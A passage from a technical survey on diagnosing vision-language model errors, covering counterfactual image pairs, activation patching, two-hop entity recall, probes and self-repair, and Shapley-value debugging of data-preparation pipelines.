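To measure use over many questions, Ding and colleagues compare counterfactual pairs, which are two images that differ only in the evidence the question is about. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the two images and $q$ the question. The model's answer is $C(v,q)$, and its boxes are $A(v,q)$. The measure is

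$$\text{USE}=\Pr\bigl[\,C(v,q)\ne C(v',q)\;\big|\;A(v,q)\not\sim A(v',q)\,\bigr]$$

The condition on the right selects the pairs in which the boxes differ, for instance in number. USE is the share of those pairs in which the answer differs too. Both images come with the same question, so its wording alone can't explain a change in the answer. USE can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

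However, it checks only whether the answer changes, not whether the change is correct. If the number of boxes goes from four to five and the answer goes from four to six, the pair still counts as use. A model with erratic answers could therefore score higher than a consistent one.

### A pig with five legs

The edited animals come from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to create side views of well-known animals and add one leg to each. After checking the results by hand, they kept 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. The full collection also includes altered logos, flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy fell to 2.5% on the five-legged mammals and 1.0% on the three-legged birds.

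Ding and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of an ordinary pig and an edited version with an extra leg. The boxes changed to match the edit, but the model gave the same answer for both pictures. The pair therefore meets the condition in the formula but doesn't count as use. The model also answered correctly when a sentence replaced the image, so its error on the edited pig is labelled "seen but not used".

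Most errors on the edited images were of a different kind:

| Result on the edited images | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the image | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Right number of boxes | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| Right answer from the text | 100% | 100% |
| Seen but not used | 26.5% | 3.6% |
| See error | 69.3% | 88.6% |

Even for Qwen, failures to see were more than twice as common as errors like the one with the pig. But Qwen answered correctly only about 7% of the time when it drew the right number of boxes, compared with 3% when it drew the wrong number. On pairs where the boxes changed, Qwen changed its answer in only 10.9% of cases and InternVL in 24.6%. For photographs with an object removed, both figures were above 75%.

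Failing to see something and failing to use what was seen can be hard to tell apart. A model that expects an animal to have four legs may draw boxes around four and skip the fifth. Under the protocol, this would count as a see error, although it comes from the same expectation that led to the wrong count for the pig.

The 100% result on the text test shows very little about thinking, because the replacement sentence states that the image was edited and gives the number of legs. The model only has to repeat that number, which is why there are no think errors on these images.

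### Why removing the image gives the wrong impression

A simpler test of whether a model uses an image is to remove it. When Ding and colleagues replaced the edited images with plain grey ones, 94.6% of Qwen's answers changed. In a sense, Qwen does rely heavily on the picture, but it relies more on seeing a pig than on how many legs the pig has. This test alone can't show that difference.

Without an image, Qwen gave the familiar count for only 16.6% of the questions, since "this animal" could be any animal. With the edited image, it gave the familiar count for 75.9%, because the picture identified the animal and so prompted the usual number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* offers similar evidence, since removing the background from the altered pictures raised average accuracy by 21 points.

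This is a practical reason to use counterfactual pairs instead of the blanked-out inputs that many modality scores rely on. Both pictures show a pig, which is the cue that triggers the usual answer, and only the number of legs changes. The disadvantage is that somebody has to make the second picture, and no such pair exists for most questions that users ask.

### More pixels or more reasoning

Ding and colleagues also tested whether each kind of failure responds to a different remedy. The first remedy gives the model more visual tokens, the pieces into which a VLM divides an image. The basic setting allows at most 256 per image, and the higher setting gives Qwen between 1,024 and 2,560. The second remedy is step-by-step reasoning, with a majority vote over five attempts. The table shows percentage accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large pictures, and MathVerse, a set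 of geometry problems.

| Questions and model | Basic | More visual tokens | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, Qwen | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 |
| V*, InternVL | 52.9 | 69.6 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| MathVerse, Qwen | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| MathVerse, InternVL | 58.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| Edited images, Qwen | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Edited images, InternVL | 7.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

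On small objects, more visual tokens raised Qwen's score by 23.5 points, while reasoning added nothing. In one example, Qwen gave the wrong colour for a swim ring, and its bounding box missed the ring entirely. On geometry, reasoning added 18.4 points and more visual tokens added little. Neither helped much on the edited images, which fits the idea that the model often fails to use what it sees in them.

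The geometry results seem to contradict *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the same Qwen model's reasoning for its wrong answers on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and Claude classified 86.9% of the wrong answers as perception errors. If perception causes so many of the errors, it is surprising that reasoning helps so much.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies looked at different errors. Ding's basic setting has no reasoning, so its errors include problems that the model can solve once it works through them. The judge read answers that already contained reasoning, and the errors that remain after reasoning may well be more about perception. But this probably doesn't explain everything, because Qwen still got 24.1% of the geometry problems wrong in Ding's study when it had a correct text and used reasoning.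 The problem sets also differ, and an AI judge can be wrong. People agreed with it in 33 of 40 checked cases, but 40 cases are too few to tell whether the true agreement rate is closer to 70% or 90%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also used text replacement to choose training questions, keeping those that two older VLMs answered incorrectly from the image but correctly from its caption. After staged training that began with these questions, the number of answers with perception errors fell from 857 to 781, and average accuracy in visual mathematics rose from 45.2% to 51.1%. Training on the same data in one mixed stage resulted in 805 answers with perception errors and 49.6% accuracy. If the judge's labels are correct, most of the perception errors remained even after training aimed at them.

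Reasoning can also make perception worse. It lowered Qwen's accuracy from 84.1% to 79.7% on photographs from which an object had been removed. Sometimes the model inferred that the missing object must be there, for example a horse under a mounted police officer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found something similar in Vision-R1, a VLM trained to reason. GPT-5 classed 55% of Vision-R1's errors as perception errors and 33% as logical ones. About a third of the perception errors disappeared if Vision-R1 had to answer earlier, but that figure is generous, because an error counted as recoverable if stopping at any one of several points gave the right answer. Still, the model also paid less attention to the image as its reasoning went on, and showing the image again raised accuracy by around 1.5 points.

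### Putting the boxes before the question

If a model draws the right boxes and then ignores them, an obvious fix is to put the boxes in the prompt before the question. This made the answers follow the boxes much more often. On the pairs with edited images, USE rose from 10.9% to 60.9% for Qwen and from 24.6% to 62.3% for InternVL.

Accuracy depends on whether the boxes are right. With more visual tokens, Qwen's accuracy on the edited images rose from 8.1% to 29.8%, while InternVL's fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because the number of boxes it drew rarely matched the true count. On photographs with a removed object, Qwen sometimes drew a box where the object had been. In these cases, it recognised that the object was gone 46.7% of the time when it answered directly, but never when its own wrong box was in the prompt.

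It is also unclear whether this repair makes the model use the image. A list of five boxes in the prompt is text, and a model can count the items on it without using the image of the pig again. If the model does this, the repair is closer to the text-replacement test than to an improvement in the model's use of vision.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tried a form of help that is harder to copy. They drew boxes or outlines on the image, or added a crop or enlargement of the relevant part, all without labels. For everyday pictures, they checked by hand that the marked region was the right one. The crops and enlargements helped the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had a weak or negative effect on several open-weight models.

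Their results also show that the problem isn't limited to small models. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions about the original images correctly, compared with 46.7% for the altered ones. The prompts in this test included a reminder of what is normally true, so the drop may be larger than with neutral questions.

### Right answers without the right boxes

The box test fails badly for InternVL on small objects. In the basic setting, its boxes were right for one of 191 questions (0.5%), but it answered 52.9% correctly. The protocol therefore labels 52.4% of all its answers "right without seeing".

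Guessing can't explain this result. Without the image, InternVL answered 35.1% of questions correctly, so the image raised its accuracy by almost 18 percentage points. With more visual tokens, it answered 69.6% correctly, though its boxes were still right only 2.1% of the time. In many of these cases, the model must have obtained useful information from the image but couldn't give the object's location, or couldn't give it precisely enough.

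The overlap standard is hard to meet for tiny objects. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the correct size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, which may be only a few pixels. A person could also notice a red swim ring on a beach but be unable to mark its edges on a blank sheet afterwards.

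For InternVL on this dataset, the test adds almost no information beyond the final score, because nearly every right answer is classed as "right without seeing" and nearly every wrong one as a see error. An engineer might conclude that the encoder misses small objects almost completely, when the weakness may lie in how the model reports positions. Qwen has the same problem, with 36.6% of its answers on the same questions classed as "right without seeing".

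A model's own descriptions can be misleading in the same way. With reasoning, Qwen solved 60.3% of the geometry problems from its own description of the figure, but 72.5% from the figure itself. It evidently used details that it had left out of the description. Any behavioural test of seeing requires the model to report what it saw in some form, and that report can be wrong or incomplete even when the model saw correctly.

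### Does the test pick the right remedy?

Ding and colleagues ran the kind of control that Vo's repair experiment lacks. Their rule gives a question more visual tokens if the model fails the box test, and reasoning if it fails the text test. They compared this rule with giving the same mix of remedies to random questions, and with giving the same questions the other remedy. The last column shows the best single setting for all questions. BEAF is the set of photographs with objects removed.

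| Questions and model | By test result | Random questions | Other remedy | Same setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF, Qwen | 86.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| BEAF, InternVL | 77.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| V*, Qwen | 80.6 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| V*, InternVL | 69.6 | 69.5 | 48.7 | 69.6 |
| MathVerse, Qwen | 72.0 | 63.7 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| MathVerse, InternVL | 65.8 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 |

The rule did better than random assignment in most rows, by 8.3 points for Qwen on geometry. It never beat the best single setting, but it usually used fewer tokens, about half as many for Qwen on geometry. These savings don't account for the tokens used to run the tests, and applying the rule required the correct answers to determine which tests the model had failed.

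The evidence that the tests can choose between seeing and thinking for an individual question is weaker. On BEAF and V*, Ding and colleagues assumed that thinking was sufficient, so the rule only decided whether to add visual tokens. On geometry, the rule could also add visual tokens when the model solved a problem from the correct text but not from its own description. Removing this step barely changed Qwen's score (72.2% instead of 72.0%) and lowered InternVL's by 1.4 points. Most of the benefit of choosing the right remedy seems to come from knowing that small objects need more visual tokens and geometry needs reasoning, which a developer could learn from the overall scores.

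To use the rule without an answer key, a developer would have to predict the test results. Simple signals, such as the model's confidence in the first word of its answer, predicted failures of the box test reasonably well, but they did no better than chance at predicting which problems Qwen would fail when working from its own description.

### A test is a separate run

Vo and colleagues warn that their labels are not "causal ground truth" and that an error may have more than one source. Their reasons include the artificial image damage and the imperfect recognition test, but even perfect tests would leave part of the problem unsolved.

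Each behavioural test is a new run with a new prompt. When Qwen drew the boxes on the pig, it had been told to find every leg, which may have changed how it processed the picture. The boxes show that it can find the fifth leg when asked to, but not that it had registered the leg when it gave the wrong count. Similarly, a question that contains the moth's name may help the model recognise it, and no name was available in the original run.

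A component fix in the captioning system also involves a rerun, but there the engineer changes the word list that the next model receives. A behavioural test changes the question given to the whole VLM, which may affect every part of it. If adding the moth's name corrects the answer, the name may have made up for poor recognition, or it may have triggered recall of a fact that the picture alone did not. The answer would improve either way, so to tell which happened, a researcher has to examine or change the model's internal states while it processes the original question.

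## Tracing an error inside a vision-language model

A VLM may correctly name the Perito Moreno Glacier from a photograph and answer a written question about which country the glacier is in, yet give the wrong country when the question refers to the photograph instead of naming the glacier. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Too Late to Recall* and call it a two-hop problem, because the model has to identify the entity (the person, place or thing in the picture) and then recall the fact about it. Behavioural tests can show that each hop works separately, but not why they fail together.

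In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy models lose this way. They built PopVQA, the question set that Vo and colleagues later used, and first had each model name the person, landmark, logo or painting in each picture. They then asked the model factual questions about the entities it had named correctly, using two forms such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

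| Model | Entities recognised | Right from the picture | Right from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The four LLaVA models lost 12 to 18 points. Qwen2-VL had a small average loss, but when answering from the picture it did 12.5 points worse on celebrities and almost 17 points better on paintings, where the picture seems to have helped it guess. Pictures can contain clues to the answer, such as a French team shirt that suggests which language the wearer speaks, so these figures may understate how often recall fails.

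When a question asked for a relative of the person in the picture, a common mistake was to name the person pictured instead. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the identity becomes available too late for the model to do more than repeat it.

### Copying a state from one run to another

In the language model inside a typical VLM, every word and every image token has its own vector, or state, which each layer updates in two steps. Attention first lets each position draw on earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The model computes the first word of its answer from the state at the last position.

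Activation patching tests whether a particular state affects the answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives an input that it answers correctly, and the researcher stores its internal states.
2. In the corrupt run, the model receives a changed input that leads to a different answer.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the changed input again, but the researcher overwrites one state with the stored one. The later layers then continue as usual.

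The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong answer. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose "Argentina" scores 4 points above "Chile" in the clean run, 1 point below it in the corrupt run, and 2.5 points above it in the patched run. The patch then restores (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 70% of the difference between the clean and corrupt runs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the numerator the indirect effect and the denominator the total effect.

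Patching corrects one component inside a single model by replacing its state with one from another run. Single patches can therefore mislead in the same way as single repairs in a pipeline, and the share each patch restores doesn't show how much of the error that component caused.

### The layer at which the picture stops mattering

Cohen and colleagues used a version of this method with two pictures. They asked the model to name the entity in the first, but at one layer they replaced all the image states with those from the second. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, replacing the states at any layer up to the 14th always made the model name the second entity. If the first picture showed LeBron James and the second the Spotify logo, the model answered "Spotify" even when it had already processed the picture of James for 13 layers.

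Replacements in later layers had less effect, and eventually the model named the first entity again. The answer switched back at about layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and layer 24 in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. By those layers, the information that decides the answer had moved from the image positions to the text positions. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, preventing the text positions from using the image in the last third of the layers made little difference, but preventing it throughout the second half ruined the answers.

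The explanation would be that identifying the entity uses up most of the layers and leaves too few for retrieving the fact. But the switch is only the latest point at which identification could happen. To test for earlier identification, the researchers froze the image states from an early layer up to layer 20. When the states were frozen from the first layer, LLaVA-MORE still identified almost half of its entities with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP. The vectors from the encoder and connector already contained enough information to identify these entities.

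The model lost more points on entities it can identify early than on the others, but it should have lost fewer if late identification causes the loss. The losses were 18.2 and 15.4 points with CLIP, and 18.3 and 17.0 with SigLIP. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present early but reach the question's positions too late. This is a weaker claim than saying the model takes too long to recognise the entity, and a deeper network might not solve the problem.

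They also ran these interventions on requests to name the entity, which the models answered correctly. The results show how identification works in a successful run, but not directly what happens when the model gets the factual question wrong.

### Facts in layers that have already run

Venhoff and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. Earlier studies of language models found that MLPs in the early layers retrieve facts about a name at the positions where the name appears, and that later layers use those facts to form the answer. If a VLM identifies the glacier only halfway through the network, the early MLPs have already run without its name. Recall then depends on which layers come after identification, and adding layers at the end wouldn't help if they don't contain the facts.

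Vo and colleagues summarise both studies as showing that recognition comes too late, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Cohen's suggests that the model needs more processing after identification, while Venhoff's suggests that it needs image vectors that the early layers can use in the same way as a written name.

Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 VLMs questions about entities shown in pictures, and asked the language model each VLM was built on the same questions with the entity named in text. For VLMs trained on images from the start, they used the VLM itself for the text version. They discarded questions about entities that the VLM couldn't name. Eleven VLMs were less accurate from the picture than the comparison model was from the name. Some differences are too small to mean much, such as 28% against 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 questions, but the LLaVA models lost 11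 to 18 points.

The researchers then looked for the layers that contribute to correct answers, using a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. The language models used early layers at the name's position and middle to late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both sets of layers for pictures, but the three LLaVA models used only the middle to late layers at the last position. Because this analysis covered only correct answers, it also shows that the LLaVA models can sometimes recall a fact without using the early layers.

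To try to correct the wrong answers, the researchers took MLP outputs from the original language model as it processed the entity's name and copied them into early layers of the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. On questions that only the language model had answered correctly, this corrected 35% of the LLaVA models' answers on average. Copying the outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and moving the LLaVA models' own image states from later layers to earlier ones corrected 13%.

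The difference between 35% and 16% supports the proposed mechanism, but probably less strongly than its size suggests. A picture contains no written name, so the researchers had to search for the best position. Their search favoured positions where the patch would push the VLM towards the language model's answer, and the random positions didn't have this advantage. They also reported the best range of layers. In addition, the copied outputs come from MLPs that are supposed to retrieve facts, so the patch may have supplied the fact itself. This would show that the fact was missing from the VLM's run, but not that late identification was the reason.

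The third piece of evidence comes from probes for recognising which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. Their accuracy was high throughout Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but in the LLaVA models it was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. The probes read the average state over the question's positions, so a low score doesn't mean the object's identity was missing from the image positions. This fits Cohen's finding that the LLaVA-MORE models could identify many entities from frozen early states.

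### Naming the entity before answering

If the early layers need the entity's name in writing, the VLM could write it itself. Venhoff and colleagues asked the VLMs to briefly describe the image, identify the entity and summarise what they knew about it before answering. The language models received a similar prompt without the image. The table shows percentage accuracy for eight of the 14 models.

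| VLM | Language model, direct | VLM, direct | Language model, with reasoning | VLM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

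The repair worked well for some models. Pixtral-Large gained 15 points and almost matched its language model, and Pixtral-12B surpassed its own. But the gains don't closely fit the proposed mechanism. The three LLaVA models should have benefited most, because they were the ones in which Venhoff and colleagues found late identification. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of its gap, but LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point and LLaVA-MORE gained no more than its language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, although its identification was early and its original gap was only two points.

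Weak models may be bad at following such a prompt. Venhoff and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5-7B often gave less structured responses with it. The prompt also calls for a description, a name and background knowledge all at once. A model could therefore do better because it processed the image more thoroughly or recalled more facts, even if the timing of identification was never a problem. The gains show that naming the entity first is useful, but they are weak evidence about why the direct answer failed.

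### Noise and matched image pairs

When the input is text, a researcher can easily make the corrupt run by replacing one name with another that has the same number of tokens, which keeps everything else in place. Nothing in an image corresponds to a single word, so many studies add random noise to the image's vectors until the model can no longer answer.

The model has probably never processed inputs with this kind of noise, just as it has probably never processed the blacked-out images used for Shapley scores. A patch may then appear important because it restores something that only noise disturbs. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on language models in which noise produced illusory patching results.

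The researchers instead use matched pairs of natural images that differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat", and the researchers copy states from the run with the puppy into the run with the goat. They took pairs from three existing datasets, which vary the objects or actions, the condition of an object, or the emotion on a face. They also generated some pairs by editing one part of a photograph, such as replacing the sand a man is sitting on with a chair.

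Golovanevsky and colleagues tested two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the older BLIP, and in both the result depended on the method. With matched pairs, MLPs in the early and middle layers had large effects, whereas with noise only the last layers stood out. The researchers trust the matched pairs because the results resemble those from swapped words and from earlier studies of language models. This is reasonable, but the resemblance isn't an independent check because nobody knows the true location in either model.

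Matched pairs can differ in more than the feature being tested. Separate photographs of a puppy and a goat also have different backgrounds, and a patch may transfer those differences too. Editing a single photograph keeps the background, but the image generator can add artefacts such as extra fingers. Matched pairs are most like the counterfactual pairs used in behavioural tests when the edit adds no such artefacts.

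Venhoff and colleagues used noise to search for important layers, adjusting its strength so that it changed each model's predictions by a similar amount. This took a setting of 6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1 or 2 for the LLaVA models, so the inputs were damaged to different degrees. Noise alone is unlikely to explain why no important early layers were found in the LLaVA models, because Gemma 3 also had a setting of 2 and still showed important layers in both places. But matched pairs would be a more convincing test.

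### One object in many positions

Studies of text-only models often patch just the last position. According to *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), this doesn't work for conflicts between an image and a model's general knowledge, because the visual information is spread over many image tokens. In tests of nine VLMs on 100 examples each, patching the whole sequence at one layer changed the answer in 60–84% of cases, while patching only the text positions changed it in at most 2%.

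The high figure for patching the whole sequence is weak evidence that the layer is important. Later layers depend only on the states they receive, so if a patch replaces the complete state at every position, the rest of the run will match the run that supplied those states, whether or not the layer is important. In the three larger models, patching only the image positions had the full effect. This result is more useful because it shows that those positions contain the relevant information, though it doesn't show which image token or which part of the object matters.

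*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does patch the last position, but to study how a model chooses between what it sees and what is normally true. Both runs use the same image, such as a blue strawberry, and only the prompt changes, so that the model answers "blue" in one run and "red" in the other. The study then copies states between the runs in both directions. Because both runs contain the same visual information, a patch at the last position can reveal how the model makes this choice, but not where it recognised the colour. The best place to patch therefore depends on what differs between the runs.

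### Readable but unused

A probe can find information in a state even when that information has no influence on the answer. Suppose a state contains two numbers, both 1 when the picture shows Robin Williams and 0 when it doesn't. The next layer uses only the first number. A probe that reads the second number will detect him every time, but changing that number has no effect on the answer. If a fault sets the first number to 0, the model will fail to recognise him while the probe still succeeds.

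The same can happen in real models. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which a model answers from general knowledge even though the correct visual evidence remains readable inside it. They also cite *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, in which researchers blurred the part of the image that the question was about. A probe on the image encoder detected the blur, but the model's answer rarely changed.

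A probe therefore can't establish when, in the two-hop failure, the model starts to use the entity's identity. High accuracy in an early layer of Qwen2.5-VL shows that a classifier could identify the object there. To show that the early MLPs use this information, a researcher would have to change it and check whether the model recalls a different fact. The frozen states in LLaVA-MORE are stronger evidence than a probe, because the model itself named the entity from them. But LLaVA-MORE's ability to name the entity early didn't reduce the loss on factual questions.

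### Later layers that compensate

A state can also matter even though removing it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required it to recall facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one layer's attention output with its output for another prompt and recorded how the later layers' contributions changed.

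"The Hydra Effect" distinguishes a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays the same, from its total effect, which includes the reactions of later layers. In one example, after attention layer 18's contribution was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that directly added 2 points would lower the final logit by only 0.6, so an engineer who relied on removal would underestimate the layer's direct effect.

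McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces the effect in a normal run is then responsible for the output, or the layers that take over when it is removed. This is the second version of the two-component example in the introduction, where either repair is enough. The problem affects errors as well as correct answers. If an engineer removes the state that caused a wrong answer and the answer doesn't change, another layer may have supplied the same wrong content.

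Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with smaller interventions and ordinary text. They removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in several families of language models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. Many heads in later layers showed some compensation, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. An engineer therefore can't correct for compensation by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor.

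Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from the model rescaling the final vector to a standard size before it computes its answer. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the same answer. This can happen even when no later layer has learned to act as a backup.

Layers also counteract one another in unaltered runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the state at each position. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer often partly reversed the contribution of the one before it. The average similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). In an OLMo model, the pattern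 was absent after 5% of training but present by 21%, so the model learns it.

Some of what a probe finds in one layer may therefore be gone after the next. All three studies tested language models on text alone, so they don't show how strong these effects are in VLMs. But many VLMs contain a language model from the same families as those tested, and its layers may well respond similarly to a patched image state.

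### How well the findings carry over to other models

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of agreement between model families. It used activation patching on Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found two pathways for visual information in all three. Which one dominated depended on the task and the data. The patches restored somewhat less in InternVL and LLaVA than in Qwen. In Qwen, patching three neighbouring layers together gave the same pattern as patching one, so the pattern probably isn't due to single-layer patches missing information spread over several layers.

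The details differ more between models. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that an attention head in BLIP links a word to the part of the image that shows the object, while the most important heads in LLaVA mainly reduce attention to uninformative patches. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* also needed separate versions of its patching code for its four VLM families because images enter their language models in different ways. It used noise for all four, so its results need the same caution as other noise-based work.

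The biggest disagreement is about when the model processes the image. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied image states from early layers into later ones to test whether the early states were already usable. In Qwen2-VL-2B, this hardly changed the output, while copying text states the same way changed it drastically. The paper concludes that the image vectors are fully processed when they enter the language model. But the result would look the same if the last layers no longer used the image, as Cohen and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Inserting states from a different picture would distinguish the two explanations.

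In PaliGemma2-10B, replacing later image states with early ones raised the paper's logit measure from 12.8 to 16.4, so the later layers must have used the early states. Together with the probe results for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, this suggests that late identification is mostly a problem in LLaVA-style models, which train on far less image data. Venhoff and colleagues also suspect that the amount of training explains the difference.

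If so, it can't explain most two-hop failures in newer models. Vo and colleagues also counted unrecalled facts in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two models in which Venhoff found early identification and a normal route to the facts. Some of these failures may come from recognition that was too coarse, and others from not using an identity that was present from the start.

If recognition was too coarse, the error may come from the image encoder, which runs before the layers these experiments changed. *Where To Look?* (2026) extends activation patching to the encoder to test whether the encoder loses information about the image. The paper compares the image patches that most affect the answer with the object's position.

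## Tracing a model's errors back through data preparation

Activation patching can show which internal state leads a model to a wrong answer, but not which training data caused it. Engineers who suspect the data have a further problem, because models rarely learn directly from the source records that engineers can correct. Programs first join tables, drop incomplete records, rescale numbers and turn text into features, and the model learns from the resulting training rows.

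*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score source records by their effect on the finished model. The researchers developed it for small models that classify tables, images and short texts, which can still be retrained to check the scores.

### One wrong warehouse, two wrong rows

Suppose a shop trains a model to predict late deliveries. Orders A and B are correct, and both ship from warehouse W, whose record gives a distance of 40 km instead of 400. A join adds the warehouse's details to each order:

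| Training row | Source records | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order A, warehouse W | 40 km |
| 2 | Order B, warehouse W | 40 km |

Both rows are wrong, but there is only one mistake to correct. Suppose the rest of the training data stays the same, and the two rows together lower the model's accuracy by 6 points. If they are equally harmful, each row has a Shapley value of −3. The value of W still depends on how the rows interact:

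| How the rows do harm | Each row | Warehouse W | Each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either row alone costs 6 points | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Each row costs 3 points | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Only both rows together cost 6 points | −3 | −2 | −2 |

In the top line, W doesn't change the score if it comes before both orders, because there is nothing to join it to. If it comes second or third, it completes at least one bad row and lowers the score by 6 points. The average of 0, −6 and −6 is −4. The row scores are the same in all three lines, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the right value for W.

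The orders also get negative scores, although they are correct. In the bottom line, the harm requires all three records, so the Shapley value can't distinguish the wrong record from the two correct ones.

To score records directly, Karlaš and colleagues define the utility of a set of source records $S$ as the accuracy of the model trained on what the pipeline makes of them:

$$u(S)=\text{accuracy of }\mathcal A(f(S))\text{ on the validation data}$$

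Here $f$ is the data preparation and $\mathcal A$ is the training. Computing the records' Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset, and 1,000 records have about $10^{301}$ subsets. Engineers can instead estimate the values by adding the records in randomly sampled orders, but this still often took an hour for 1,000 examples.

### Running the pipeline once

The first shortcut uses provenance, a record of which source data produced each training row. Every source record gets a variable that is 1 if the record is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The program runs the pipeline once and attaches a formula in these variables to each training row. In the example, row 1 has $a\cdot w$ and row 2 has $b\cdot w$, so setting $w$ to 0 removes both. The program can work out the training rows for any subset in the same way, without preparing the data again.

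This works efficiently for three kinds of pipeline. The last column shows how computing time grows with the number of source records $N$ and training rows $M$ when the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Pipeline | Example | Formula for a row | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Turn each record into numbers | $a$ | $N^2$ |
| Fork | Add rotated copies of each image | $a$ for every copy | $M^2N^2$ |
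| Join | Add warehouse details to orders | $a\cdot w$ | $N^4$ |

A filter counts as a map if it keeps or drops each record based on that record's own values. In a join, each order can match only one warehouse, but a warehouse can match many orders.

Many pipelines also contain a step that depends on the whole dataset, such as rescaling a column by its mean. Every output row then depends on every input record, and the formulas become too large. Karlaš and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean once from all the data and using it for every subset. With this approximation, their method covers the vast majority of the roughly 500,000 pipelines they examined at Microsoft.

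### Replacing the model with its nearest neighbours

With provenance, the data doesn't have to be prepared again, but the model still has to be retrained. The second shortcut avoids retraining by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and labels a new example by majority vote among the $K$ most similar training rows.

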